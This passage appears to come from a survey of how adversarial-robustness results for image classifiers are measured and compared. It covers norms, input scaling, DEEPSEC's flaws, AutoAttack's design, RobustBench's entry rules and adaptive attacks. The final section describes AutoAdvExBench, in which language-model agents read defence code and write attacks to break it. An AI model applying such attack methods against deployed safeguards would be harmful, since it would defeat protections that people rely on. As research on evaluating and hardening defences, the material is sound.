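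Similarly, an image's minimal ℓ2 distortion, d, limits its minimal ℓ∞ distortion to a range. The nearest adversarial example under ℓ2 has an ℓ∞ distortion of at most d, so the minimal ℓ∞ distortion is at most d too. Every adversarial example has an ℓ2 distortion of at least d, and therefore an ℓ∞ distortion of at least d/√n, where n is the number of input values. On CIFAR-10, the top of this range is 55 times the bottom. For example, Carlini and Wagner's mean ℓ2 distortion of 0.33 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network would put the mean ℓ∞ distortion anywhere from 0.006 to 0.33, and they measured 0.013 with their ℓ∞ attack.

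Measured ratios don't provide a rule of thumb for converting between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distortion either. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 distortion was about 25 times the ℓ∞ distortion on CIFAR-10 but only 11 times on MNIST.

A proved guarantee in one norm implies a weaker guarantee in another. A model with no adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 has none within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255. In the other direction, an ℓ∞ guarantee of 8/255 implies an ℓ2 guarantee of only 0.031.

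### The scale of the inputs

The two papers' distortions must be measured on the same pixel scale. A distortion of 0.1 on pixel values between 0 and 1 becomes 25.5 on a scale from 0 to 255, and 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. Many programs also standardise an image before it reaches the network, by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation. The subtraction shifts the original and altered images equally, so the distance between them stays the same. But dividing by a standard deviation of 0.25 turns 0.1 into 0.4, and a reader who overlooks this will think the model is four times as robust as it is. Rescaling multiplies ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distortions by the same factor and doesn't change ℓ0.

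A single conversion factor is not enough if the program standardises each colour separately. With standard deviations of 0.2 for red and 0.25 for blue, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 on the standardised image allows a change of 0.08 in red and 0.1 in blue, so no single ℓ∞ budget on the original image allows the same set of perturbations.

Tables of data make the problem worse because their columns have different units. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested models that detect fraud or predict loan defaults. They standardised the numerical columns and gave the attacker an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, which is a tenth of each column's standard deviation. If loan amounts had a standard deviation of $8,000, the attacker could change a loan by up to $800. Categories, such as the type of payment card, become columns of zeros and ones, where the same budget can turn a 1 into 0.9, a value that no real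 record contains. Neither change is comparable to an ℓ∞ distortion of 0.1 on a photograph, although papers would report all three as ε = 0.1.

### Which inputs and outcomes count

Researchers often attack only a sample of the test images to save time. If robust accuracy is near 50%, a random sample of 1,000 images gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. When two papers use separate samples of this size, the difference between their figures has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a gap of less than 4 points could easily be chance. Using the same images for both models removes much of this noise, since an unusually hard sample tends to be hard for both. A sample that isn't random, such as the first images of the MNIST test set, which are easier than the rest, adds a bias that the standard error doesn't measure.

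Papers also calculate robust accuracy over different sets of images, because some leave out images that the model already got wrong before the attack. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 images correctly, and 48 of those are still labelled correctly after an attack. Robust accuracy is 48% if all images are counted and 60% if only the 80 are, so 48% in one paper and 60% in another may describe the same result.

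The attacker's goal can change the figure even more. Suppose a model's only labels are "cat", "dog", "deer" and "truck", and the nearest points it labels "dog", "deer" and "truck" are at distances of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.4 from a picture of a cat. An untargeted attack needs a distortion of 0.4, an attack on a random wrong label needs 0.9 on average, and an attack on the hardest label needs 1.4. For targeted attacks, the success rate and the model's accuracy also need not add up to 100%. If an attacker aims for "dog" on 100 images of cats, and the model answers "dog" on 30, "deer" on 20 and "cat" on the rest, the attack's success rate is 30% and the model's accuracy is 50%.

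Papers also need to state how they count failed attacks. Suppose that an attack fools a model on eight of ten images, and that the distortions for those eight have a mean of 1.0 and a maximum of 2.0. Dropping the two failures gives a mean of 1.0, while assigning them the largest distortion found, as Siedel and colleagues did, gives 1.2. If one paper reported 1.0 and a later one reported 1.2, the difference would look like a 20% improvement in robustness.

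### What the attacker knows, may change and tries

A black-box attack and a white-box attack can give very different distances for the same model, as they did for the noisy defence in Dong and colleagues' tests.

The changes an attack is allowed to make affect its results, even when two tests share a budget. In a loan record, the monthly instalment follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term, so an attack that shifts each column separately usually produces an impossible record. Zeng and colleagues compared two ways of dealing with this on data from Lending Club, a loan company. In one test, they ran an ordinary attack and then discarded the impossible records, which left an average of 3.7 valid records that fooled the model. In the other, the attack corrected the record as it went along and altered only the fields that a borrower controls, and it found an average of 2,832.3 such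 records.

The attacker in the second test had less freedom but succeeded about 765 times as often, because the attack looked for valid records from the start. A reader who saw only the first figure would conclude that the model was almost impossible to fool. Real limits on the attacker can also reduce successes. On a data set of online payments, correcting the records during the attack produced more valid successes, but protecting the fields the attacker couldn't control then suppressed them.

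The choice of attack can reverse a ranking of defences. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) attacked CIFAR-10 networks with projected gradient descent (PGD) at 10, 20 and 50 steps, and with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of several strong attacks. The figures below are robust accuracies for two of the training methods. PGD training is standard adversarial training, which takes several attack steps for each training image. SSAT takes only one and uses less compute.

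| Training | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 48.35% | 46.74% | 46.31% | 44.33% |
| SSAT | 52.40% | 51.70% | 51.46% | 38.33% |

SSAT is ahead by 4 points under the 10-step attack and behind by 6 under AutoAttack. Going from 10 to 50 steps lowers SSAT's score by less than one point, so a researcher who checked only whether more steps made the attack stronger would have found nothing wrong.

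### DEEPSEC and its critics

A shared platform might remedy these mismatches, but its comparisons can still be disputed. Ling and colleagues (2019) built DEEPSEC, which put many published attacks and defences into a single program, and concluded that the defences were all "more or less" effective. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, argued that the comparisons were unsound.

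Carlini's main objection was that most of DEEPSEC's comparisons did not attack the defences. DEEPSEC generated adversarial examples on an undefended network and then showed the same images to each defended one. This measures whether attacks transfer from one network to another, but it is little evidence of how a defence would fare against an attacker who can work on the defended network directly. He had raised the point earlier on the project's GitHub page, in *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), using the example of a processor that stores its bytes in an unusual order. Such a processor would stop all existing malware, but only until someone rewrote the malware for it.

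DEEPSEC's developers answered that their paper had stated the assumption that the attacker knows the original network but is unaware of any defence. They added that an attack designed for a particular defence depends on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove such an attack is the best one. They also said that users could attack most of the defended networks by loading them into the program in place of the original.

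The point about skill is correct and applies to every measured distortion, but it doesn't justify replaying old images, because running an unmodified standard attack on the defended network takes no special skill. In his reply of March 2019, Carlini set aside the dispute about what a security evaluation should be and asked the developers to state the restriction beside every general conclusion. He reported that a speaker at another conference had already quoted DEEPSEC as evidence that defences work against white-box attackers.

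Replaying images also changed which images counted, because DEEPSEC tested the defended networks only on altered images that had fooled the undefended one. An attack called LLC, which takes one step towards the label the network considers least likely, had fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 network on 134 of 1,000 images. ILLC, a stronger version with many steps, had fooled it on all 1,000. Against a network with PGD training, DEEPSEC gave LLC a success rate of 39% and ILLC a rate of 16.3%. LLC therefore looked much better, although it had fooled the defended network on only about 52 images and ILLC had fooled it on 163. How the defended network would have handled LLC's other 866 images is unknown.

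Another problem was averaging accuracy across attacks. Suppose that one defence keeps 90%, 90% and 0% accuracy under three attacks, while another keeps 50% under each. The first has the higher average, 60%, but an attacker who knows this will choose the third attack, which always succeeds. Even the lowest of the three figures can overstate robustness, because an attacker may use a different attack for each image. An image should therefore count as robust only if it withstands all of them. DEEPSEC marked a simple form of adversarial training as the best CIFAR-10 defence on average security. Carlini points out that earlier work had found this defence less accurate under attack than PGD training in every norm tested.

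DEEPSEC's averages also mixed norms. By Carlini's calculation, a score of 60% means that an attacker fails 60% of the time when choosing the ℓ∞ threat model with 50% probability, ℓ2 with 45% and ℓ0 with 5%, then picking one of the matching attacks at random. Nobody attacks a system this way. The averages included attacks that some defences were not claimed to withstand. PGD training on CIFAR-10, for example, was claimed to be robust only to ℓ∞ perturbations below 0.031.

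The shared program contained errors of its own. On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 30.4% for the fast gradient sign method, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same network. He ran DEEPSEC's version 16 times and found a mean of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. His 66% is almost five standard deviations above that mean, so chance does not explain the gap. Two runs of the same code could easily differ by 10 points, yet DEEPSEC printed no error bars. Its version of PGD training used a smaller network than the original, mixed in unaltered images and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83, so its results could not show that the original method was weak.

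In an unfinished draft, Carlini lists further gaps between DEEPSEC's paper and its code. The paper did not say how many steps its gradient attacks took. For one attack, it gave a pixel range of −0.5 to 0.5, whereas the code used 0 to 1. Both ranges have a width of 1, so distances would not change, but applying the printed range to images stored from 0 to 1 would turn every bright pixel grey. Carlini also objects that DEEPSEC reported success rates for attacks with no budget, for which only the distance is informative. Finally, DEEPSEC compared detectors, which reject suspicious inputs instead of classifying them, at false-alarm rates between 1.5% and 9.0%, even though a detector that rejects more inputs of every kind will catch more attacks.

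Most of these faults would have been hard to see from the published tables. Carlini could find several of them because Ling and colleagues had released their code, which is a good reason to share code.

### Comparing models and comparing methods

Someone choosing which of two trained networks to deploy only needs to know which is more robust under the same test, not whether its advantage comes from the training method, a larger network or more data. A researcher who claims that one training method is better than another has to hold network size and training data constant.

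Published results seldom allow a like-for-like comparison. Pan and Yao point out that the leading entries on public leaderboards such as RobustBench differ in architecture, training length and data, and that some train on hundreds of millions of generated images. They also warn that so much synthetic data may weaken the separation between training and test images and so inflate the scores.

Their benchmark compares 21 versions of adversarial training, most of them designed to be fast. Standard PGD training is slow because it runs a multi-step attack on every batch of images. The cheaper methods mostly take one step, which can cause catastrophic overfitting: the network suddenly loses nearly all its robustness during training while its clean accuracy stays high. Pan and Yao rewrote all the methods in one program and trained the same 18-layer network with each, for 100 passes through the data,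 with the same optimiser and no extra images. They repeated every run with three random seeds. These are some of the mean results on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.35% | 48.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 s |
| PGD training, weight averaging | 82.36% | 55.05% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |
| NU-AT | 80.98% | 55.33% | 50.10% | 2,937 s |
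| LIET | 80.68% | 56.69% | 49.99% | 2,605 s |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 53.99% | 48.64% | 1,824 s |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 50.74% | 32.46% | 2,943 s |

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or beat PGD training with much less computation. That conclusion looks much stronger against some baselines than others. Weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's parameters during training, raises PGD training's AutoAttack score by 6 points. Pan and Yao say they applied it to every method, but they list PGD training both with and without it, so the plain version apparently did not use it. LIET scores almost 6 points higher than plain PGD training, but half a point lower than PGD training with weight averaging. A paper that used weight averaging for its own method, but took its baseline from an older paper that did not, could attribute the 6-point gain to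 a better training method.

The saving in computation is better supported. LIET came within a point of the best score and took 37% as long. However, methods trained for the same number of passes through the data can still use different amounts of computation. FGSM-RS-CS finished in about a quarter of the time that PGD training took, and it might have done better with a larger network or a longer run. Pan and Yao report time and memory alongside accuracy but do not equalise them, so readers have to weigh the trade-off themselves.

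ELLE's results show why one run per method is not enough. Its AutoAttack score had a standard deviation of 25.27 points over three seeds. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce the reported mean and standard deviation, and a paper that ran it once could have reported either number. Under the 10-step PGD attack, the standard deviation was only 3.46 points. Pan and Yao used this attack on held-out images to choose which version of each network to keep, so they may have missed a collapse that AutoAttack exposed.

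The results of a controlled comparison may also change under other conditions. Pan and Yao write that the rankings broadly persist across data sets, but NU-AT has the second-best AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 and the worst on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Their paper also gives no norm or budget for its attacks. Its scores can therefore rank the methods within the benchmark, but comparing them with another paper's requires finding those settings elsewhere.

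### Perturbations outside the four norms

Some attacks warp an image or cover it with artificial fog. Their strength has a setting, but that setting is in no common unit, and a fog strength of 5 is neither larger nor smaller than an ℓ∞ distortion of 8/255. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) proposes a score for such cases, called Unforeseen Attack Robustness or UAR. It compares a model's accuracy under an attack with the accuracy of a reference model trained on that same attack. In outline,

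$$\text{UAR}=100\times\frac{\sum_k \text{Acc}(\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_k \text{Acc}_{\text{ref}}(\varepsilon_k)},$$

where the ε_k are several strengths of the attack. If a model's accuracy at three strengths is 60%, 30% and 0%, and the reference model's is 80%, 60% and 40%, the score is 100 × 90/180 = 50. The units of strength drop out, so a score for fog and a score for warping are on the same scale. A score near 100 means that the model does about as well as one whose designers knew the attack in advance.

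OpenAI found that testing too narrow a range of attack strengths can reverse the conclusions, as it can with ordinary budgets. Its researchers chose the widest range at which people could still recognise the images, then checked it against adversarially trained models. That check requires a strong model because an attack uses all of a large budget only when the defence is strong. Against an undefended network, even a very large budget may leave the image almost unchanged.

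UAR can also show when training against one norm reduces robustness to another. When OpenAI's researchers trained networks against increasingly large ℓ∞ perturbations, robustness to ℓ1 perturbations rose and then fell, while ℓ∞ robustness stayed about the same. An ℓ∞ score alone would not have shown that decline. The researchers recommend testing against attacks unlike those used in training, and they supply several, including fog, snow and elastic warping.

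But the score depends on the reference model. If the reference averages only 20% accuracy against an attack, a model with a UAR of 100 still misclassifies 80% of the images on average. A badly trained reference raises every other model's score. Two papers' UAR figures are therefore comparable only if both used the same reference accuracies and attack strengths, which is why OpenAI published its calibrated strengths and trained models along with the attacks.

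### What a paper has to state

The most useful thing a paper can publish is the distortion found for each test image, with failures marked. Readers can then calculate the mean, the median or the whole robustness curve and apply their own rule to misclassified images. For a distortion figure to be reusable, the paper also has to state:

- the norm and the scale of the inputs when the researchers measured the distance, including any standardisation;
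- the test images, how the researchers chose them, and whether images that the model already got wrong count as zero;
- the attacker's goal, and for targeted attacks the rule for choosing the target;
- what the attacker knows and may change, and whether the attack ran on the defended model itself;
- the attack's name, number of steps, step size and restarts, and any limit on its budget;
- the number of failed attacks and how the summary figure treats them;
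- the statistic reported and its spread over repeated runs;
- for a claim about a training method, the architecture, training data and computing time of every model compared.

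## Fixed attack suites and leaderboards

A paper can describe its test in full and still report a robustness figure that is much too high because its attack was weak. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues tried to prevent this with a checklist of common mistakes for researchers to check for in their own evaluations. A year later, other researchers built AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The leaderboard's maintainers run AutoAttack on the entries, so the results don't depend on the designers' own tests.

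### The 2019 checklist

Much of the checklist covers ways to tell whether an attack is working. For instance, doubling the number of steps should not produce more adversarial examples, and an attack that uses the gradient should beat one that doesn't. Four other items affect whether readers can compare papers.

Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve of attack success against distortion budget, extended until the attack succeeds on every input. Checking for 100% misclassification tests the attack rather than the model, because an attack with no limit on distortion must be faulty if it fails on any input. Readers can't detect such a fault when a paper reports results for only one small budget.

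They also want the worst result for each image, not the worst attack on the whole test set:

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\,\min_{a}\, f(a(x))\quad\text{instead of}\quad \min_{a}\,\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\, f(a(x)).$$

Here a(x) is the image x after attack a, and f is 1 if the model still labels it correctly and 0 if not. Suppose two attacks each leave 60 of 100 images correctly labelled, but only 35 images are labelled correctly under both. The formula on the left gives 35% and the one on the right gives 60%. Carlini and colleagues say the two values are often very close in practice.

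When a paper quotes an earlier defence's accuracy, it should use the figure under the strongest known attack. If the designers claimed 99% and later work reduced this to 80%, the paper should use 80%. Otherwise a new defence with a true accuracy of 85% looks worse than an old one that it beats.

Researchers should release their code and the exact trained network they tested. The team that examined a group of 2018 conference defences spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them. This extra work may help explain why, by Carlini and colleagues' estimate, only one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

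They warn that the items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Some useless defences probably satisfy the whole list, and some of the strongest defences of the time, including PGD training, did not. The warning was justified, since Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even authors who tried to follow the checklist could get their evaluation wrong. They blamed the lack of a test that works without retuning for each defence, and built AutoAttack to provide one.

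### How AutoAttack works

Projected gradient descent, the usual attack, requires the user to choose a step size and a loss to maximise, and a bad choice of either can invalidate the test. AutoAttack starts with Auto-PGD, a version that sets the step size by a fixed rule.

The first step is 2ε, the full width of the range in which each pixel may move. With 100 steps in total, Auto-PGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size in either of two cases:

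- fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss;
- the step size stayed the same at the last check, and the highest loss so far has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the search restarts from the best image so far. The large early steps explore the whole permitted region, and the small later ones refine the result. Each move combines three-quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move, so the search doesn't change direction too abruptly. Croce and Hein used the same numbers for every model.

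Auto-PGD first maximises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label. This loss is the standard choice, but it fails when a network's logits are very large because the gradient rounds to zero, as happened with defensive distillation.

The second attack therefore runs Auto-PGD with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

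The numerator is the correct label's logit minus the largest wrong one, and the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 6, 2 and 1 and the first label is correct, the loss is −(6 − 2)/(6 − 1) = −0.8. Multiplying every logit by 100 still gives −0.8, so a designer cannot defeat this loss by enlarging the logits. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, with a slightly different denominator, and runs it against the nine highest-scoring wrong labels, which on CIFAR-10 are all of them. One CIFAR-10 network, whose cross-entropy gradient was almost entirely zero, kept 79.67% accuracy under the first attack but only 41.16% under the second.

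The third attack, FAB, is a minimum-distortion attack aimed at each of nine wrong labels. AutoAttack counts it as successful if the distortion it finds is within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so masked gradients do not affect it. It tries random changes to the image, using up to 5,000 queries, and keeps those that move the model's scores towards a misclassification.

The attacks run one after another, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to get misclassified. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model labels correctly without an attack and still labels correctly under all four. On a CIFAR-10 network by Xiao and colleagues, the combination lowered accuracy further than any single attack did. The network's clean accuracy was 79.28%. Run separately, the four attacks left 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%, so FAB never succeeded.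 Together they left 18.50%.

No single attack in the suite would have been safe to rely on alone. Croce and Hein compared each attack with the best attack on each model. The largest gap was 89 percentage points for the cross-entropy attack, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but less than 12 for the attack with the new loss.

### How far published figures fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the original result, which the designers had obtained with an attack that used 180 restarts and needed far more computation.

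The median fall across the 46 models in Croce and Hein's main table was only about 4 points. If every figure had dropped by that amount, the ranking of the defences would have stayed the same, but the falls were very uneven. The next table shows six of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that they tested at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with each network's rank among the 25. Apart from PGD training, the defences are named after the researchers who proposed them.

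| Network | Published | AutoAttack | Place by published figure | Place by AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 36.45% | 1 | 17 |
| Wang and Zhang, first network | 66.9% | 26.93% | 2 | 22 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 59.53% | 3 | 1 |
| Zhang and Wang | 60.6% | 36.64% | 4 | 16 |
| Wang and Zhang, second network | 58.6% | 29.35% | 5 | 21 |
| PGD training | 47.04% | 44.04% | 17 | 10 |

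Four of the five networks with the highest published figures turned out to be less robust than plain PGD training, which they had appeared to beat by more than 10 points. Some published figures come from only part of the test set, but sampling error cannot explain drops of 24 to 40 points.

Croce and Hein also tested randomised defences. For these, they averaged 20 gradients at each step to reduce the noise and left out FAB, because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a slight random change in the network can undo them. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was below the published figure in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven.

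### RobustBench and its entry rules

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this kind of re-evaluation into a permanent leaderboard. It covers ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 4/255 on ImageNet, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The attacker has white-box access. Separate lists rank models by their accuracy on images with non-adversarial corruptions.

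To enter a model, its designers must have a public paper describing the method and send the trained network to the maintainers, who repeat the evaluation. Designers who supply only their own AutoAttack result can get a temporary entry marked "unverified". Each entry lists the architecture, the clean accuracy and any extra training data. If another attack reduces a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard also shows that lower figure in a column for the best known robust accuracy. These rules apply two items of the 2019 checklist, because earlier defences are listed with the accuracy measured after they were broken and the maintainers have the exact network.

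The rules exclude three kinds of defence that tend to make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust.

- Models whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, for example because they round the input. Attacks without gradients work less well, and replacing the blocked gradient with an approximation takes a method designed for each defence.
- Models with random components. The same image may receive different labels on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy has to change. Randomness also makes the gradients noisy, and averaging does not always remove the problem.
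- Models that solve an optimisation problem for each input before they return a label. Computing a gradient through that procedure is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable figures to admitting more kinds of defence. They promised to relax the rules if someone develops a dependable standard test for the excluded types. Readers can't infer a defence's quality from its absence from RobustBench. Randomised smoothing, for example, breaks the rule on randomness even though it comes with a proof of robustness.

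By July 2026, the leaderboard held 186 models trained to resist attacks, according to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*. These are the most robust entries in each category:

| Data set and budget | Models | Clean accuracy of top entry | Robust accuracy of top entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
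| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

In Croce and Hein's tests of early 2020, the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations was 59.53%. The top leaderboard entry had reached 66.56% by March 2021, with larger networks and extra training data, and is now at 75.28%. The top four entries all use MeanSparse, a 2024 method, and Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024. This could mean that progress has stalled, or only that researchers have stopped submitting models.

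### The cost in clean accuracy

RobustBench lists each model's clean accuracy, but a reader also needs to know what an ordinary network would have scored. Bunzel compared each of the 186 models with the best ordinary classifier on the same data set and, where possible, with an ordinary network of the same architecture. The table gives the mean gaps in percentage points. The last column uses only exact matches of architecture.

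| Category | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 87.49% | 12.0 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 91.79% | 7.7 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 66.61% | 29.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 73.12% | 17.9 | 8.5 (30 models) |

Someone choosing a model to deploy could use the best ordinary classifier, so the larger gap is the accuracy they would give up by choosing a robust model instead. Part of that gap comes from comparing older architectures with better ones, so the last column is a better measure of how much accuracy is lost to robust training itself.

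Even the last column is an estimate, because Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and software libraries, where training recipes differ, instead of training the networks himself. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ category used extra data. If their ordinary counterparts did not, the comparison understates the loss in ordinary accuracy. Many of the largest networks have no published score for an ordinary version, so Bunzel paired them with a similar architecture. The table leaves these networks out.

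Robust models lose less clean accuracy than they used to. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the mean clean accuracy of new entries rose from 87.14% in 2018 to 91.42% in 2024. The current leader scores 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, so it makes about 13 times as many errors on unperturbed images.

### What a fixed suite misses

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every model, so unlike an adaptive attack, it cannot exploit the peculiarities of a particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after a defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how the defence works and limited only by the threat model.

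The best evidence of the need for adaptive attacks comes from Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They attacked thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one well below the original claims. In most cases the defended model did no better than a comparable undefended model. They told the designers before publication, and the designers of twelve accepted the result.

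Almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020, including almost all of the thirteen. Lack of effort therefore no longer explained why defences failed. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. No single approach worked on all thirteen, so they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

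They selected the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the thirteen-out-of-thirteen result does not estimate the failure rate of published defences in general. Earlier evaluations had similar results, however. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Carlini and Wagner had evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that a later study had broken seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference. By its account, adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, but it scales poorly to large models and does not carry over to other threat models. Certified defences also hold, but usually only for perturbations too small for a person to see.

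None of this tests AutoAttack directly, since Tramèr and colleagues finished their attacks before it appeared. The network by Xiao and colleagues allows a direct test, because both teams examined its defence. The defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient is of little use to an attacker. Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack found 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack had therefore exposed most of the overestimate, but its figure was still at least two and a half times the true robust accuracy.

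Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. RobustBench also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, partly to stop designers from tuning their models to AutoAttack. After the case above, Croce and colleagues added a warning that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. This is a sensible check for masked gradients, but it depends on Square Attack succeeding. If a defence stops all four attacks, no warning appears and the model gets a high score.

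Attacks from outside the AutoAttack suite have barely changed the results of the top entries. In 2021, the lowest known accuracies of the three leading CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ attacks were at most 0.06 percentage points below their AutoAttack results. All three networks used forms of adversarial training, which researchers have tried for years to break without success. For such models, AutoAttack is probably close to the best known attack, though comparisons with larger pools of attacks are a stricter test of this. AutoAttack results are much less reliable for new kinds of defence.

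### Disputes about the budget

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that the benchmark's ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong because a simple filter can detect the perturbations. They trained a CIFAR-10 network without any defence, attacked it in several ways, and passed the altered images to a detector that looks for traces of an attack in each image's patterns of coarse and fine detail. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and escaped detection.

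The detector cut AutoAttack's success rate from 100% on the undefended network to 0%, but DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack still succeeded 53% and 43% of the time. On a small version of ImageNet, enlarging the images from 32 to 64 pixels a side lowered AutoAttack's success from 11% to about 4% but barely changed DeepFool's. Lorenz and colleagues report that AutoAttack still did worse than the other methods at smaller budgets.

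These results show that AutoAttack's images are easy to recognise, but they are weak evidence about the benchmark, because robust accuracy depends on whether any adversarial example exists within the budget, not on how conspicuous AutoAttack's example is. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the smallest perturbation that works, which is tiny on an undefended network. AutoAttack's main attacks use as much of the budget as they can, even when a much smaller perturbation would work. Siedel and colleagues measured a mean ℓ2 distance of 0.146 for their ordinary CIFAR-10 network, while a perturbation that fills the 8/255 budget can reach 1.74.

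The detector's test was also easy, because none of the attacks tried to avoid detection, and detectors have done poorly against attacks that do. The detector also rejected some unaltered images. Its published score implies a rate of about 8%, if the test contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered images. Repeating the experiment on adversarially trained networks, where small perturbations rarely succeed, would be more informative about RobustBench.

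Croce and colleagues themselves accept that robustness within the standard budgets is necessary but not sufficient for safety in real use.

A leaderboard with one budget also shows very little of each robustness curve. RobustBench gives only two points, clean accuracy and accuracy at ε. Wang and Zhang's first network starts at 92.82% and falls to 26.93% at 8/255, while PGD training starts at 87.14% and falls to 44.04%. The curves must cross somewhere between 0 and 8/255, but these points do not show where, so a user who expects perturbations of 3/255 cannot tell which network to choose. Croce and colleagues add a note beneath an entry when its designers were aiming at something other than accuracy at the standard budget, but the note does not supply the missing part of the curve.

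### Can adaptive testing be standardised?

Tramèr and colleagues meant that no fixed program could adapt itself to every defence. Their claim doesn't cover a language model that can read a paper, inspect the code and write its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well such models do this. The team includes Carlini and Tramèr, who had both ruled out automation in 2020.

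The benchmark gives a language model the description of a defence and its code. The model has to produce altered images that the defended classifier misclassifies. Scoring needs no human judgement because the evaluator only measures the classifier's accuracy on those images. The task and the scoring are the same for every defence, but the attack can vary.

While assembling the collection, the team found that the field was far from following the checklist's advice on code. They searched 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 with distinct defences and public code, but could run the code from only 46. The usual obstacles were outdated software libraries and missing instructions, and the team stresses that failing to run the code does not make a paper wrong. The 46 papers yielded 51 working implementations. The team added 24 more from a self-study course, whose creators had rewritten defences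 from the literature to be as easy to analyse as possible.

An agent here is a language model that can run programs, look at the results and try again. When the team published the benchmark in March 2025, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The system that did best on the real implementations succeeded on 21% of them, but on only 54% of the exercises.

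Attacks on some of the defences had already been published, and the models may have seen them in training. The team did not consider this a major concern, partly because giving the model the relevant attack paper did not raise its success rate much. They also caution that a successful attack does not prove a defence is broken, because they may have tested a simplified version or used poor settings.

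These results are from early 2025, and language models have become far better at programming since then, so the 21% is a poor guide to what an agent could do in late 2026. Even in early 2025, an agent's failure to break a defence was not good evidence that the defence was robust, because human researchers had already broken more than thirty published defences.

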